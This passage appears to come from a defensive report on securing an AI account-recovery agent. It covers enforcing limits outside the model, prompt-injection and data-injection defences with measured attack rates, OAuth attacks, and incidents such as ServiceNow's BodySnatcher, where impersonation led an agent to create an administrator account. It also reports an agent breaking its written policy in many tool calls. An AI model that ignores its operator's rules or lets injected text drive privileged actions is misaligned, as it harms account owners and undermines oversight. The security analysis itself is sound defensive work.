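OWASP's December 2025 list covers ten risks, some of which, such as tampered components and unsafe code execution, depend more on how a company builds an agent than on which recovery actions it may take. The limits in the table reduce the risks of tool misuse and of identity and privilege abuse, because they leave the agent fewer powers to misuse. They also fit the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. But moving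 two actions to human reviewers increases the operator's exposure to another risk on the list, people's excessive trust in agents.

The table does not cover memory poisoning, in which false information stored earlier influences an agent later. An agent that keeps notes between conversations might treat a stranger's old claim as fact, so the operator should store the results of identity checks in the account's records rather than in the agent's memory. The table also omits one part of identity and privilege abuse. Snyk, a security company, explains that when an agent has no distinct identity, it is hard to attribute actions and enforce least privilege. The operator should therefore log the agent's requests under the agent's own name rather than under a borrowed staff account.

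The entry on cascading failures could mislead an identity provider. TechRepublic summarises it as errors in one agent spreading through connected agent workflows. But one wrongly recovered account can open accounts on dozens of relying sites without a second agent, so a provider could follow that entry and still overlook its largest risk. The provider can address this by basing the agent's permissions for each account on what that account opens.

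### Whether a limited agent is still useful

An operator might object that an agent with so few powers is no more useful than a help page. People often contact support because the ordinary form has failed, perhaps after they lost access to their mailbox, and the agent can only request the action they need. Meta built its assistant after complaints that people with hacked accounts could not get help.

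For many lockouts, the agent could still do as much as the ordinary process. Most of the major websites in the 2024 test reset a password by email alone, and the agent can send a reset link. Unlike a help page, it can also suggest trying a familiar device or point out that a second address is still on file. If the person needs a new address, the agent can collect the proof and start the waiting period at any hour, so the person can still recover the account, though more slowly.

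The objection is stronger for someone who has lost every form of proof. The agent can explain the situation to them and pass the case to staff, but can do little else. Giving the agent more power would help this person only if it could accept their story without evidence, and an impostor could tell the same story.

An operator can give the agent more freedom where mistakes do little harm. For accounts that don't give access to others, software can approve requests without staff, and the owner can still object during the wait. This could cover most requests if most of the provider's customers never use its sign-in on other sites.

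## Enforcing the limits outside the model

A table of permitted actions has no effect until something enforces it. An access control has to work every time, including when the person in the chat is trying to defeat it. The agent's prompt, the text that its operator writes and the model reads before every conversation, is the easiest place to put the rules, but it can't guarantee that. If the operator wrote there that the agent must never send a reset link to an unfamiliar address, the model would usually obey, but not always.

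### Why an instruction is not an access control

A rule in the prompt does not change what the tools can do. If the reset tool accepts any address, it will send a link to whichever one the model supplies. The rule influences only what the model chooses to do, and the stranger's messages influence that too.

Models also break written rules when nobody is attacking them. In *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a way to turn written policies into software checks, an agent without such checks broke its policy in 36.8% of the tool calls that changed something, even on the more lenient of two readings. The tools still carried out such calls, and the task could look finished. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules, but its operator would still not know which conversations would go wrong.

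Training a model to resist manipulation does not fully protect it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have worked for over a decade to defend models against inputs designed to fool them and still have no complete solution. They conclude that developers should build systems that stay secure even when someone fools the model.

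A filter that screens messages for attacks has the same weakness, because it is usually another model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that could revise its attempts after seeing which ones worked. One filter had stopped every attack in a fixed set of examples, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attacks succeeded against it.

The alternative is to treat the model's tool call as a proposal, which a separate program allows or refuses after looking up the relevant facts in its own records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this decision should be made at each tool call, not at the start of a session. The paper also distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which establishes whether that request is permitted. A recovery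 agent may prove to the reset tool that it is the provider's own agent, but that does not show that anyone is entitled to the account it names.

A check outside the model limits the agent to a fixed list of actions, however the model behaves. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this with two small open models. With the check in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 of 156 against the larger one. All 14 exploited the same task, in which the agent wrote false content into a report that the rules allowed it to write. The success rate differed between the models, but no attack on either one led to an action outside the rules.

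### An owner and an impostor make the same request

Suppose a person uses their provider account to sign in to 12 ordinary sites. They have left their job and lost the work mailbox the provider has on file, but they still have a backup code and their phone. An impostor wants the same account and has persuaded the phone company to move the owner's number to a new SIM card. The owner and the impostor both tell the agent they have lost their mailbox and ask it to add a new address.

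Assume that the model believes both stories and proposes the same tool call. The account opens ordinary linked sites, so the operator's rules require two independent proofs and a week's wait. The check then gathers these facts:

| What the check needs to know | Where it looks | Owner | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the account opens | Provider's record of tokens it has issued | 12 ordinary sites | 12 ordinary sites |
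| Do the proofs belong to this account? | Log of the service that verified the codes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there enough proofs? | Same log | Yes, a backup code and a texted code | No, only a texted code |
| Are the proofs independent? | Account's recovery settings | Yes | No, there is only one |
| Are they recent? | Time stamps in the log | Yes, four minutes old | Yes, two minutes old |
| Is the account free of objections and holds? | Account's own record | Yes | Yes |
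| Can the person read mail at the new address? | Log of a code sent there and returned | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Operator's rules | Start the week's wait and notify the owner | Refuse |

The model supplies only the new address and the choice of action. The other facts come from records that the agent cannot edit. An operator can accidentally break this condition, for example by letting the agent write "identity confirmed" in case notes that the check reads. Someone who persuaded the agent to write that note could then use it to pass the check.

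After a refusal, the agent should still be able to tell both people which kinds of proof the provider accepts, without revealing how many sites the account opens. An owner who has misplaced the backup code can then look for it and try again.

If the impostor had also stolen the backup code, the check would approve the request, and only the week's wait and the notices would still protect the owner.

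### Designs for keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns for agents that handle untrusted text. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers illustrate the patterns with ten case studies rather than measured attack rates.

The action selector is the pattern closest to a recovery agent. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, and the action's results do not return to the model. The model is useful because people describe problems in many ways. A customer who writes three paragraphs about a lost phone and one who types "can't log in" could both get the same action, such as a reset link to the address on file. Another pattern, context minimization, removes the customer's message before the model writes its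 reply, so hidden instructions in the message cannot alter the reply.

One of the case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot that can arrange returns and cancel orders, and the danger is that one customer gets it to act on another's order. The researchers suggest either asking customers for their login details when the chatbot tries to act, or preventing the chatbot from reaching anyone else's data during the session. The first option doesn't work for account recovery, because a locked-out person cannot log in. The second is possible and useful, but the person asking for recovery chooses the account at the start, so the provider still has to check their right to it.

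CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models and ordinary software. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, one model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from untrusted material such as emails. The software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on these labels.

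The labels matter because attackers can plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against such attacks, which succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. Separating the two models reduced that to 25.0%, and adding ordinary policies on the labels reduced it only to 23.1%. A strict version, which also tracked untrusted data's indirect influence on the program, stopped every attack. However, writing complete policies is much harder outside a test, according to the paper. These results are a reason to distrust any value a stranger can supply during account recovery, since a false email address contains no instruction for a filter to find.

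*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a rule check between an agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. Each rule allows or forbids calling a tool with particular values. For instance, a rule might let the agent send messages only to one named recipient. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the check blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. An ordinary program checks whether each update permits anything new. Updates that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, and the rest need approval.

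Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a human reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and to zero with hand-written rules.

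Ma and colleagues tested Progent independently. It was one of five defences that almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on an agent using the model GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacker got past the other four but made no progress against Progent.

CaMeL and Progent are both designed to protect an honest user whose agent reads something malicious, such as an email. The Progent paper states explicitly that it trusts the user. In account recovery the malicious text may come from the user, so the standard set-up would let an impostor's request determine the plan or the rules. An operator can still use either design by treating the conversation as untrusted data. With CaMeL, the provider's recovery procedure would replace the user's request, and the chat would go to the model that has no tools. With Progent, the operator would write fixed rules, which the system applies before any rules it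 generates for a task. The published success rates do not cover these arrangements, so an operator would have to test them.

### The cost in completed tasks

A check that blocks too much makes an agent useless. CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). Agents make mistakes, so they would probably fail some of the remaining 23% even without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes its loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Shi and colleagues report almost no loss of completed tasks with Progent. But Ma and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested either made agents considerably less useful or were insecure.

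*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) put small programs in front of an agent's tools to check each call against the database. The agent completed more tasks because the programs blocked mistaken changes that it could not have undone. A similar check might help a recovery agent by stopping it from replacing the address on the wrong account when two accounts have similar names.

How much time a check adds depends on whether it uses a language model. *NOMOS* compared its compiled checks with a version of an earlier design in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change. The second model made the simulated conversations take 74% longer on average, while a compiled check took microseconds. The slower design also lets the stranger's words influence the decision again.

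Two designs from autumn 2026 check where a value came from as well as what it is. *ToolFence* (2026) requires each sensitive value to appear in the output of a particular trusted tool, and refuses the call if that tool has not run. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent paying a caterer may make only one payment, to the account in the company's vendor records, so a fraudster can't redirect it by emailing a different account number. Similarly, a reset tool that accepts only an account, and no address, gives an attacker no way to supply a different address.

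When its rules do not cover a call, *Trident* sends the call to the user for approval. A recovery agent would have to send it to staff instead, because the user may be an impostor. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed limit on how many approval requests an agent can make, which would stop an impostor from flooding the staff's queue.

These checks should reduce a recovery agent's usefulness less than a general assistant's. The agent has perhaps six actions and a fixed procedure, so its operator can write the rules in advance without needing a model to draft them for each task. The checks mostly burden owners who lack the required proof, and any system that enforced the same requirement would burden them too.

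### A permission for one account and a few minutes

The check decides whether an action may go ahead, but if the agent's software holds a permanent key to every account, anyone who steals that key can bypass the check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an "antipattern" because they last a long time and do not identify who is using them.

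A safer arrangement uses a single-use ticket, building on an idea that Hardy's work suggests. After the check approves the request, it issues a ticket containing the account's subject identifier, the exact action, the new address and an expiry time five minutes later. The agent's software passes the ticket to the tool without showing it to the model, so an attacker cannot get the model to reveal it. *ToolFence* uses up a permission before it sends the call, so two simultaneous calls cannot use the same one.

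When an action has a week's wait, the first ticket should only start the wait, because a ticket that stayed valid for a week would be worth stealing. At the end of the week, the software repeats the check and issues a new ticket if the account has no objection or hold. An owner who objects on the sixth day therefore stops the change, even though the original request was valid.

OAuth extensions provide much of this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes one that restricts a token to a particular service and another that lets a request include structured details of the permissions it seeks. The July version of the IETF draft *AI-Auth* (Kasselman et al., 2026) also describes transaction tokens. A service exchanges a broad access token for a short-lived one that covers a single transaction and becomes useless if someone alters the details, such as the amount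 of a payment. For account recovery, the protected detail would be the new email address.

### Standards that begin with a signed-in user

Standards bodies are working on how an agent should act for a person. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) in October 2025. The paper describes a need for clearer practices in how agents prove their identity and get permission. It recommends building on established protocols such as OAuth 2.0 and managing agents as carefully as other users, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*.

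The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how that would work. It is a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The agent takes the place of the photo-printing site in an ordinary OAuth exchange. The user signs in at the provider, preferably with a passkey, and the agent receives an access token that identifies both the user and the agent.

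The July version also says that a confirmation in the chat is not authorization by itself. If the agent needs further approval, the provider can send a notification to the user's phone, and the provider makes the final decision.

These standards are unfinished. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September 2026, according to the IETF's record of the draft. An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025), would have had the login request name the agent and ask for the user's explicit consent. A later version of that proposal, by Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), expired in February 2026. That same month, NIST asked for comments on a project about agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST received more than 600 responses,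 and the project was still being planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). An operator whose supplier promises compliance with "agent identity standards" should ask which documents the supplier means.

None of this solves the main problem in account recovery. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains, OAuth starts with an account owner who has already proved their identity and who then issues a token. A newer proposal, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), also starts with an authenticated user's consent. A locked-out person can't start there, because they need help proving their identity.

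The phone notification helps someone who has forgotten a password but still has a registered phone. For someone who has lost both, the only route in the draft that would technically work is for the agent to get a token on its own behalf. That token shows what the agent may do but doesn't identify the person it is acting for, so the agent would be a confused deputy, a program with valid authority that can be tricked into using it for the wrong person.

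The provider has to fill this gap itself. The service that verifies recovery proofs can take the place of OAuth's sign-in and consent pages and issue the narrow ticket once the proofs are sufficient. The ticket should record that it was issued after a recovery, so that software can apply stricter limits than after an ordinary login. The provider should not expect much help from NIST soon, since Booth and colleagues plan to start with agents inside companies and may consider public-facing ones later.

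### When ordinary code is the part that fails

Meta blamed the Instagram failure on ordinary code, not on the model. If Meta is right, that code let some requests through without a proper check. Operators still need a check outside the model, because a model could not have reliably replaced it, and they also need to make sure that no request can bypass it.

Meta promised to fix the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", where requests come in. If Meta makes the repair only there, requests that come in another way won't be protected. A check inside the function that sends the link would cover the agent, the web form, the mobile app and the support staff's console, because all of them have to call that function. Meta's review of similar recovery processes may find other faulty entry points, but a developer could add a new one later.

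Progent has a comparable limit. An operator can install it as a proxy, a separate program that the agent's requests pass through, without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues note that the proxy cannot protect tools built into the agent, because their calls do not go through it. Installing Progent inside the agent's software covers those tools too, but requires code changes. Even then, Progent governs only the agent, and staff could still reset the same account through a console with weaker rules.

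Staff sometimes need exceptions, for example when an owner has proved their identity in person. The shared check should allow these exceptions only with a record of the evidence and a second employee's approval. A separate staff tool that skips the check would recreate the problem.

The function that sends the link should also refuse by default, by requiring a valid ticket from every caller. If a developer forgets the check when building a new route, the route has no ticket and sends nothing, and the provider will learn of the mistake when owners complain. It should refuse when the records are unavailable too. Nobody could then recover an account by this route during a database failure, so the provider needs to restore the service quickly and resist pressure to switch the check off.

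Developers can also test ordinary code more thoroughly than a model's judgement. Six of the facts in the table of the owner and the impostor are yes-or-no questions, which have 64 possible combinations of answers. Only one combination, six times "yes", should start the wait for a new address. A program can try all 64 through each of four routes, a total of 256 tests, every time a developer changes the code. Developers can't test a model this way, because nobody could list every conversation that a stranger might have with it.

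A test that asked for a reset with an unfamiliar address and confirmed that no link went out should have easily caught the fault Meta described. Meta has not said whether it had such a test. One could have passed because it used a different path from the faulty one, so the tests have to cover every route. Developers can also remove the address check from a test copy to see whether the tests fail, as they should if they cover it.

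The rules can be wrong even when the code enforces them perfectly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. Progent's comparison of old and new rules can help by identifying every change that would permit something new, which a human can then review. The comparison would flag a developer's change to allow resets to unfamiliar addresses, but not a rule that had been too lenient from the start or a route with no rules.

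Tests of single requests can miss a harmful sequence. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of several permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. The tests should include sequences in which each step looks acceptable, such as a new address and a reset requested in separate conversations. They should confirm that the check blocks the reset until the week's wait is over.

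## Checking how linked sites accept a login

The provider's checks determine who gets an account back, but what the account opens depends on how each relying site handles a login. A site that checks logins poorly can let in a stranger whom the provider never accepted, and researchers have spent more than a decade finding such faults and writing rules against them. An operator should know these rules, partly because the provider has to follow several of them. A supplier may also cite them as evidence that its recovery agent is safe, although they have little to do with recovery.

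### Attacks on the login itself

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, built a mathematical model of the web, with browsers, relying sites, providers and attackers, and tried to prove that OAuth is secure. While working on the proof, they found four attacks, which they confirmed on real software. They proposed a fix for each and proved the repaired version secure in the model.

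Some attacks on OAuth target the codes and tokens. The login code that travels through the person's browser can leak if the provider sends it to the wrong address or if it stays in the browser's history. In another attack, the provider's redirect also passed on the password the person had just typed, so a dishonest site could collect it.

Other attacks confuse a site about which provider a person chose to sign in with. A site that offers several providers has to remember that choice. If an attacker who runs one of the providers misleads the site about it, the site may send the attacker a code that an honest provider issued. Fett and colleagues traced this problem to the OAuth standard, in which the provider's reply did not reliably show who had sent it.

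Attackers can also exploit weak checks at the relying site. Two of the four attacks could sign a person in to the attacker's account without the person noticing, and the attacker could then read whatever the person saved there. Some sites have accepted an access token without checking which site the provider issued it to, so a dishonest site could use its visitors' tokens to impersonate them on those sites.

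*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025) is the IETF's current advice on these problems. The table sets out its main rules.

| Target | What goes wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Return address | The provider sends the code to an attacker's site | The provider accepts only an exact match with the registered address |
| Code | An attacker uses a code that leaked | The site ties each code to the login attempt that produced it |
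| Access token | Anyone who obtains the token can use it | The provider ties the token to the site that received it, and limits it to one service and the fewest permissions |
| Choice of provider | The site sends a code to the wrong provider | The provider identifies itself in its reply, and the site compares this with the provider it recorded |
| Start of the login | A person's browser completes a login that an attacker began | The site accepts only replies that match a one-time value it created for that browser |
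| Password | Another site receives the provider's password | Sites never collect it, and the provider never forwards it |

Proof Key for Code Exchange, which providers must support, ties a code to a login attempt. The site generates a random secret when the login starts and sends the provider a scrambled version of it. To exchange the code for tokens, the site must send the original secret, which the provider checks against the scrambled version. Someone who has stolen only the code cannot exchange it without the secret.

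Not every rule in the table is compulsory. Providers must compare return addresses exactly, and a site that uses several providers must guard against confusion between them. Tying access tokens to the site that received them is only recommended, so a provider can meet every requirement and still issue tokens that work for whoever holds them. The rules are also still changing. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, December 2025) proposes additions to cover threats that researchers had found since the earlier documents.

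### Why a wrong recovery passes every check

Fett and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot sign in to an honest site as another person unless the attacker controls the provider, the person's browser, or a site that the person has given their provider password. The proof depends on the provider recognising its own customers. In the model, people sign in at the provider with a username and password, a step the researchers treat as outside the scope of OAuth. An impostor who persuades a recovery agent to reset the password then knows it, so the guarantee no longer applies.

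Suppose this impostor clicks the sign-in button on the photo-printing site. The provider sends the code to the site's registered address. The one-time secret is correct, because the login began in the impostor's own browser. The provider identifies itself correctly and issues the tokens to the right site. Each rule compares one part of the exchange with another, and here all the parts match. The only error is that the provider has signed in the impostor as the account's owner, which the printing site has no way to detect.

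Lodderstedt and colleagues list five kinds of attacker that OAuth should withstand, including operators of malicious websites, people who control the network, and people who have obtained a leaked message or an access token. The list does not include someone the provider has signed in by mistake. This is a reasonable limit for a protocol meant to let sites rely on the provider's judgment of who a user is, but it means the rules do nothing to reduce the harm from a wrong recovery.

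Compliance with OAuth security practice therefore doesn't show that a recovery agent is safe. It is still worth having, because it closes routes into linked accounts that don't involve recovery. But it covers less than it sounds like it does. The 2016 proof assumed that every honest site followed the recommended practices, and it did not directly cover OpenID Connect. It also did not cover what a site does with its own accounts after a successful login, which is where many of the problems with linked accounts arise.

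### Stolen tokens at Facebook and Drift

An attacker who steals tokens from a provider can reach many accounts without recovering any of them. This happened to Facebook in September 2018. *Security Update* (Rosen, 2018) attributes the fault to a feature that showed people how their profile looked to somebody else. The page wrongly included a video upload tool, which produced an access token with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app. The token belonged to the person whose view the page imitated, not to the person using the feature. Attackers used these tokens to move from one account to the next.

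Facebook cancelled the tokens of almost 50 million accounts that it believed were affected, and of another 40 million as a precaution. Facebook later concluded that the attackers had used tokens to get information from about 30 million accounts. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) put the number at about 29 million, including 3 million in Europe, and fined Meta €251 million.

The stolen tokens might also have let the attackers into other websites, since Facebook was then the most widely accepted sign-in provider. Rosen (2018) wrote in *Facebook Login update* that the company had searched its logs for all outside apps installed or signed in to during the attack, and had so far found no evidence that the attackers had entered any. Facebook had an interest in that result and had been investigating for only a week, but its logs were the right place to look because it takes part in each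 Facebook login. The case suggests that attackers do not always use the access they have, though that is not a safe assumption for planning.

Rosen also told people they did not need to change their passwords. The attackers had tokens, not passwords, so cancelling the tokens shut them out of Facebook. Cancelling tokens after a wrong recovery would achieve much less, because the impostor could sign in again with the new password.

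In August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to get into Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of their own customers. Drift's customers had given it OAuth access to these accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August and then searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

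Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later Google reported that the thieves had also obtained tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The stolen tokens opened the services connected to Drift, and the data in those services might contain keys to other services.

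The chat agent in Google's report mattered because its supplier held permissions from hundreds of customers. The report does not describe anyone tricking the agent. A company that buys a recovery agent may create the same arrangement with more dangerous permissions. If the supplier keeps a permanent token that can reset passwords, a thief who copies it can use it without talking to the agent. The single-use tickets described earlier limit this risk.

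The operator should ask the supplier which tokens it stores, what each one permits, and how quickly the operator can cancel them without the supplier's help. It should also ask whether each token works only from the supplier's own systems. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this protection, which makes a leaked token useless unless the thief has also stolen its secret key. A thief who has broken into the supplier's servers may have both.

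### Matching people by email address

Some failures begin when a relying site uses an email address instead of the subject identifier to decide which account a login should open. Sites do this because a customer who registered with a password and later clicks the Google button expects to find the same account. The site has no record of that customer's subject identifier, so the email address is the only thing the two logins have in common.

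In *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws*, Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis tested sites that accept Facebook logins and treated this merging as correct behaviour, a definition they noted was compatible with Facebook's guidelines. They regarded a second, separate account as counter-intuitive. They also pointed out that flaws in how sites combine passwords with shared sign-in are outside the login protocol, so tools that check the protocol cannot detect them.

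Merging accounts by email address is much riskier when the site skips the sign-in that NIST requires before linking, and riskier still when the site uses the address to identify the user at every login.

| Event | Site matches by provider and subject identifier | Site matches by email address |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes their address at the provider | The owner finds their account | The owner gets an empty account, or somebody else's |
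| An email company gives an old address to a new customer | The new customer gets a new account | The new customer enters the previous holder's account |
| A stranger's provider account shows the owner's address | The stranger gets a new account | The stranger enters the owner's account |
| A recovery agent gives the owner's provider account to an impostor | The impostor enters the owner's account | The impostor enters the owner's account |

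A site that matches logins by email address treats a user whose address changes as a different person. Matching by subject identifier prevents the first three problems in the table but not the last, because a wrongly recovered account keeps its identifier.

The stranger's case in the third row happened with Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. In June 2023 the security company Descope described a flaw it called nOAuth. An administrator of one organisation could add an email address to an account there without showing that anyone in the organisation controlled the address, and Microsoft passed it to relying sites. Any site that matched people by email address would then open the real owner's account. The owner's employer could not prevent this by requiring two-factor authentication, because the login never went through the employer's systems.

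Two years later another security company, Semperis, tested 104 business applications that accepted Microsoft sign-in. Nine of them, about 9%, were still vulnerable despite the wide publicity, and each exposed its own customers. The proportion may differ for consumer websites or other providers.

These cases also matter to a provider whose recovery agent can add an address to an account. If the provider passes the new address to relying sites before confirming it, a mistake could expose someone unconnected with the account being recovered. The provider should confirm the address first, as NIST requires before a service uses an address for recovery. The provider can use an OpenID Connect field to tell the site whether it has verified an address, but verification shows only that the person controlled the address when the provider checked.

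### Accounts that a stranger set up first

Matching accounts by email address can also harm someone who has not yet joined a site. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (Sudhodanan and Paverd, 2022) examines cases in which a stranger registers an account with another person's email address and keeps some way into it. The person later joins the site and starts using that account. The stranger only needs to know the address and guess which sites the person will join.

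The researchers began with the 150 most popular websites on a global ranking and could test 75 of them. They excluded the others for reasons such as language, registration requirements they could not meet, or similarity to a site already tested. Between January and June 2021, they tested the sites by hand for five kinds of weakness, using accounts they had created. They found 56 weaknesses in total, and at least 35 of the 75 sites had one or more.

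| What the stranger keeps | Sites tested | Sites vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| The original password, after the person joins through shared sign-in | 54 | 13 |
| An open session that survives a password reset | 74 | 19 |
| Another login or contact method on the account | 49 | 12 |
| An unfinished change of email address | 72 | 11 |
| A login through a provider that did not confirm the address | 3 | 1 |

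The sample does not represent the whole web. Popular sites probably spend more on security than most, so Sudhodanan and Paverd considered their results a conservative estimate. They reported their findings to the companies, so some of these sites will have improved since. Zoom rated the two reports it received as high severity and fixed the faults. LinkedIn began ending other sessions by default after a password change. WordPress.com marked the reports "Not Applicable".

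Three of the five weaknesses work through account recovery. The person tries to register, learns that their address already has an account, assumes they forgot it and resets the password. They control the mailbox, so the recovery is correct by any normal standard, but the stranger still has an open session or a second login. An AI agent could therefore judge every claim correctly and still return accounts that other people can enter. The operator should check that recovery removes other people's access as well as restoring the owner's.

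Instagram was one of the vulnerable services. In 2021 a stranger could leave their own phone number on an account and use that number to sign in after the victim recovered the account. Instagram replied that its verification emails included a link for reporting suspicious registrations, and that users were responsible for checking their profiles for unfamiliar contact details. Sudhodanan and Paverd doubted that many people would act on such an email, because earlier research had found that users often make poor security decisions. Instagram, Dropbox, LinkedIn, WordPress.com and Zoom were also identity providers, so an account that an attacker had prepared at any of them could give access to the victim's accounts on other sites.

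The best defence is for a site to confirm an address before allowing any use of the account. Many sites send the confirmation message but let people start at once, to make registration easier. The researchers also recommend that when a password is reset, the site should end all other sessions, cancel any unfinished change of address, and ask the person which linked logins and contact details to keep, removing the rest by default. A recovery agent's tools can carry out all these steps in ordinary software, so none of them needs to depend on the agent to start it.

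### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw at ServiceNow, made public in January 2026, let strangers gain access to AI agents with wide powers through email-based linking. ServiceNow sells software that companies use for internal work such as IT support. Employees can reach its chatbot from outside applications such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to work out which employee is writing. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw, and the company named it BodySnatcher.

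ServiceNow had added new connections to the chatbot for AI agents to use, and these had two faults. Every customer's system accepted the same secret from an outside program, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company that used these connections. The connections also linked an outside user to an employee's account using only an email address, and the rest of the conversation then ran with that employee's permissions. The company's single sign-on and two-factor authentication could not stop an attacker, because the attacker never signed in.

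AppOmni considered these faults fairly minor on their own, since a stranger could send messages but could not see the replies. The AI agents made them serious. ServiceNow had given customers a ready-made agent that could create records of any kind, including user accounts. Costello showed that someone impersonating an administrator could have this agent create a new administrator account and then sign in to it normally, so their access no longer ended with the conversation.

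AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts a week later. It also removed the agent that Costello had used. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes the flaw more cautiously than AppOmni's report does. It states that someone who had not signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. AppOmni called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a claim that also advertises its services. TechInformed recommended the catalogue's wording as the safest basis for companies assessing their exposure.

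The two descriptions are compatible, because an administrator is normally allowed to create other administrators. The narrower wording makes clear that the damage depended on whom the stranger impersonated, but it leaves out the agents' role in turning permissions into actions. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker could do more at a company that had built more agents for powerful or sensitive tasks.

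Nobody appears to have used the flaw in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" on 14 January 2026, and ServiceNow said it knew of no case against its customers, according to Red Hot Cyber. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because Costello said ServiceNow's conversation logs did not show whether someone had impersonated the user. To detect an attack, investigators would have had to notice an unfamiliar internet address in other logs, or a new account with an outside email address.

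By Meta's explanation, Instagram's software did not compare the email address in a request with the one on the account. ServiceNow's software did match the address to an account, but then treated the match as proof of identity. Email addresses are rarely secret, so a correct address only shows which account a person is asking about.

AppOmni recommends that companies require two-factor authentication before linking an outside identity to an account, approve each agent before it goes into use, and remove agents that nobody needs. An operator of a recovery agent should also remove any of its other agents that nobody needs, because if a wrong recovery gives an impostor an employee's account, the impostor can also use every agent that will act for that employee.

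### What a relying site should ask for

A relying site cannot correct the provider's mistakes, but it can ask for information that limits their effects. The simplest to request is the subject identifier. A site that has been matching customers by email address can record the identifier the next time each customer signs in. Because that sign-in still relies on the address, the site should also ask for a second proof if the account holds anything valuable.

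Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or a change of delivery address, the site can also ask the provider to check the person again. OpenID Connect lets the site request this regardless of any earlier sign-in, or only if the last check is older than a given number of seconds. When the site sets an age limit, the ID token must contain the time of the last check. The site has to read that time and refuse a token that is too old, because its request travels through the person's browser, where an intruder could remove the age limit.

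Few linked sites seem to require a repeat check. Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis found that only 0.8% of the Facebook-linked sites they tested had fully enabled one. Without it, an intruder with a person's stolen Facebook session cookie can enter the linked sites. The study covered one provider, and many of the sites may have had little worth protecting, but the rate was so low that sites with more to protect probably lacked the check too.

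Requiring a fresh login protects against a stolen cookie or an unattended computer. It does not stop an impostor after a wrong recovery, who can enter the new password every time. For its most sensitive actions, a site needs a proof that the provider cannot reset, such as the tax service's hardware key in the earlier example. The site then needs its own recovery process for people who lose the key, and a weak one would bring the problem back.

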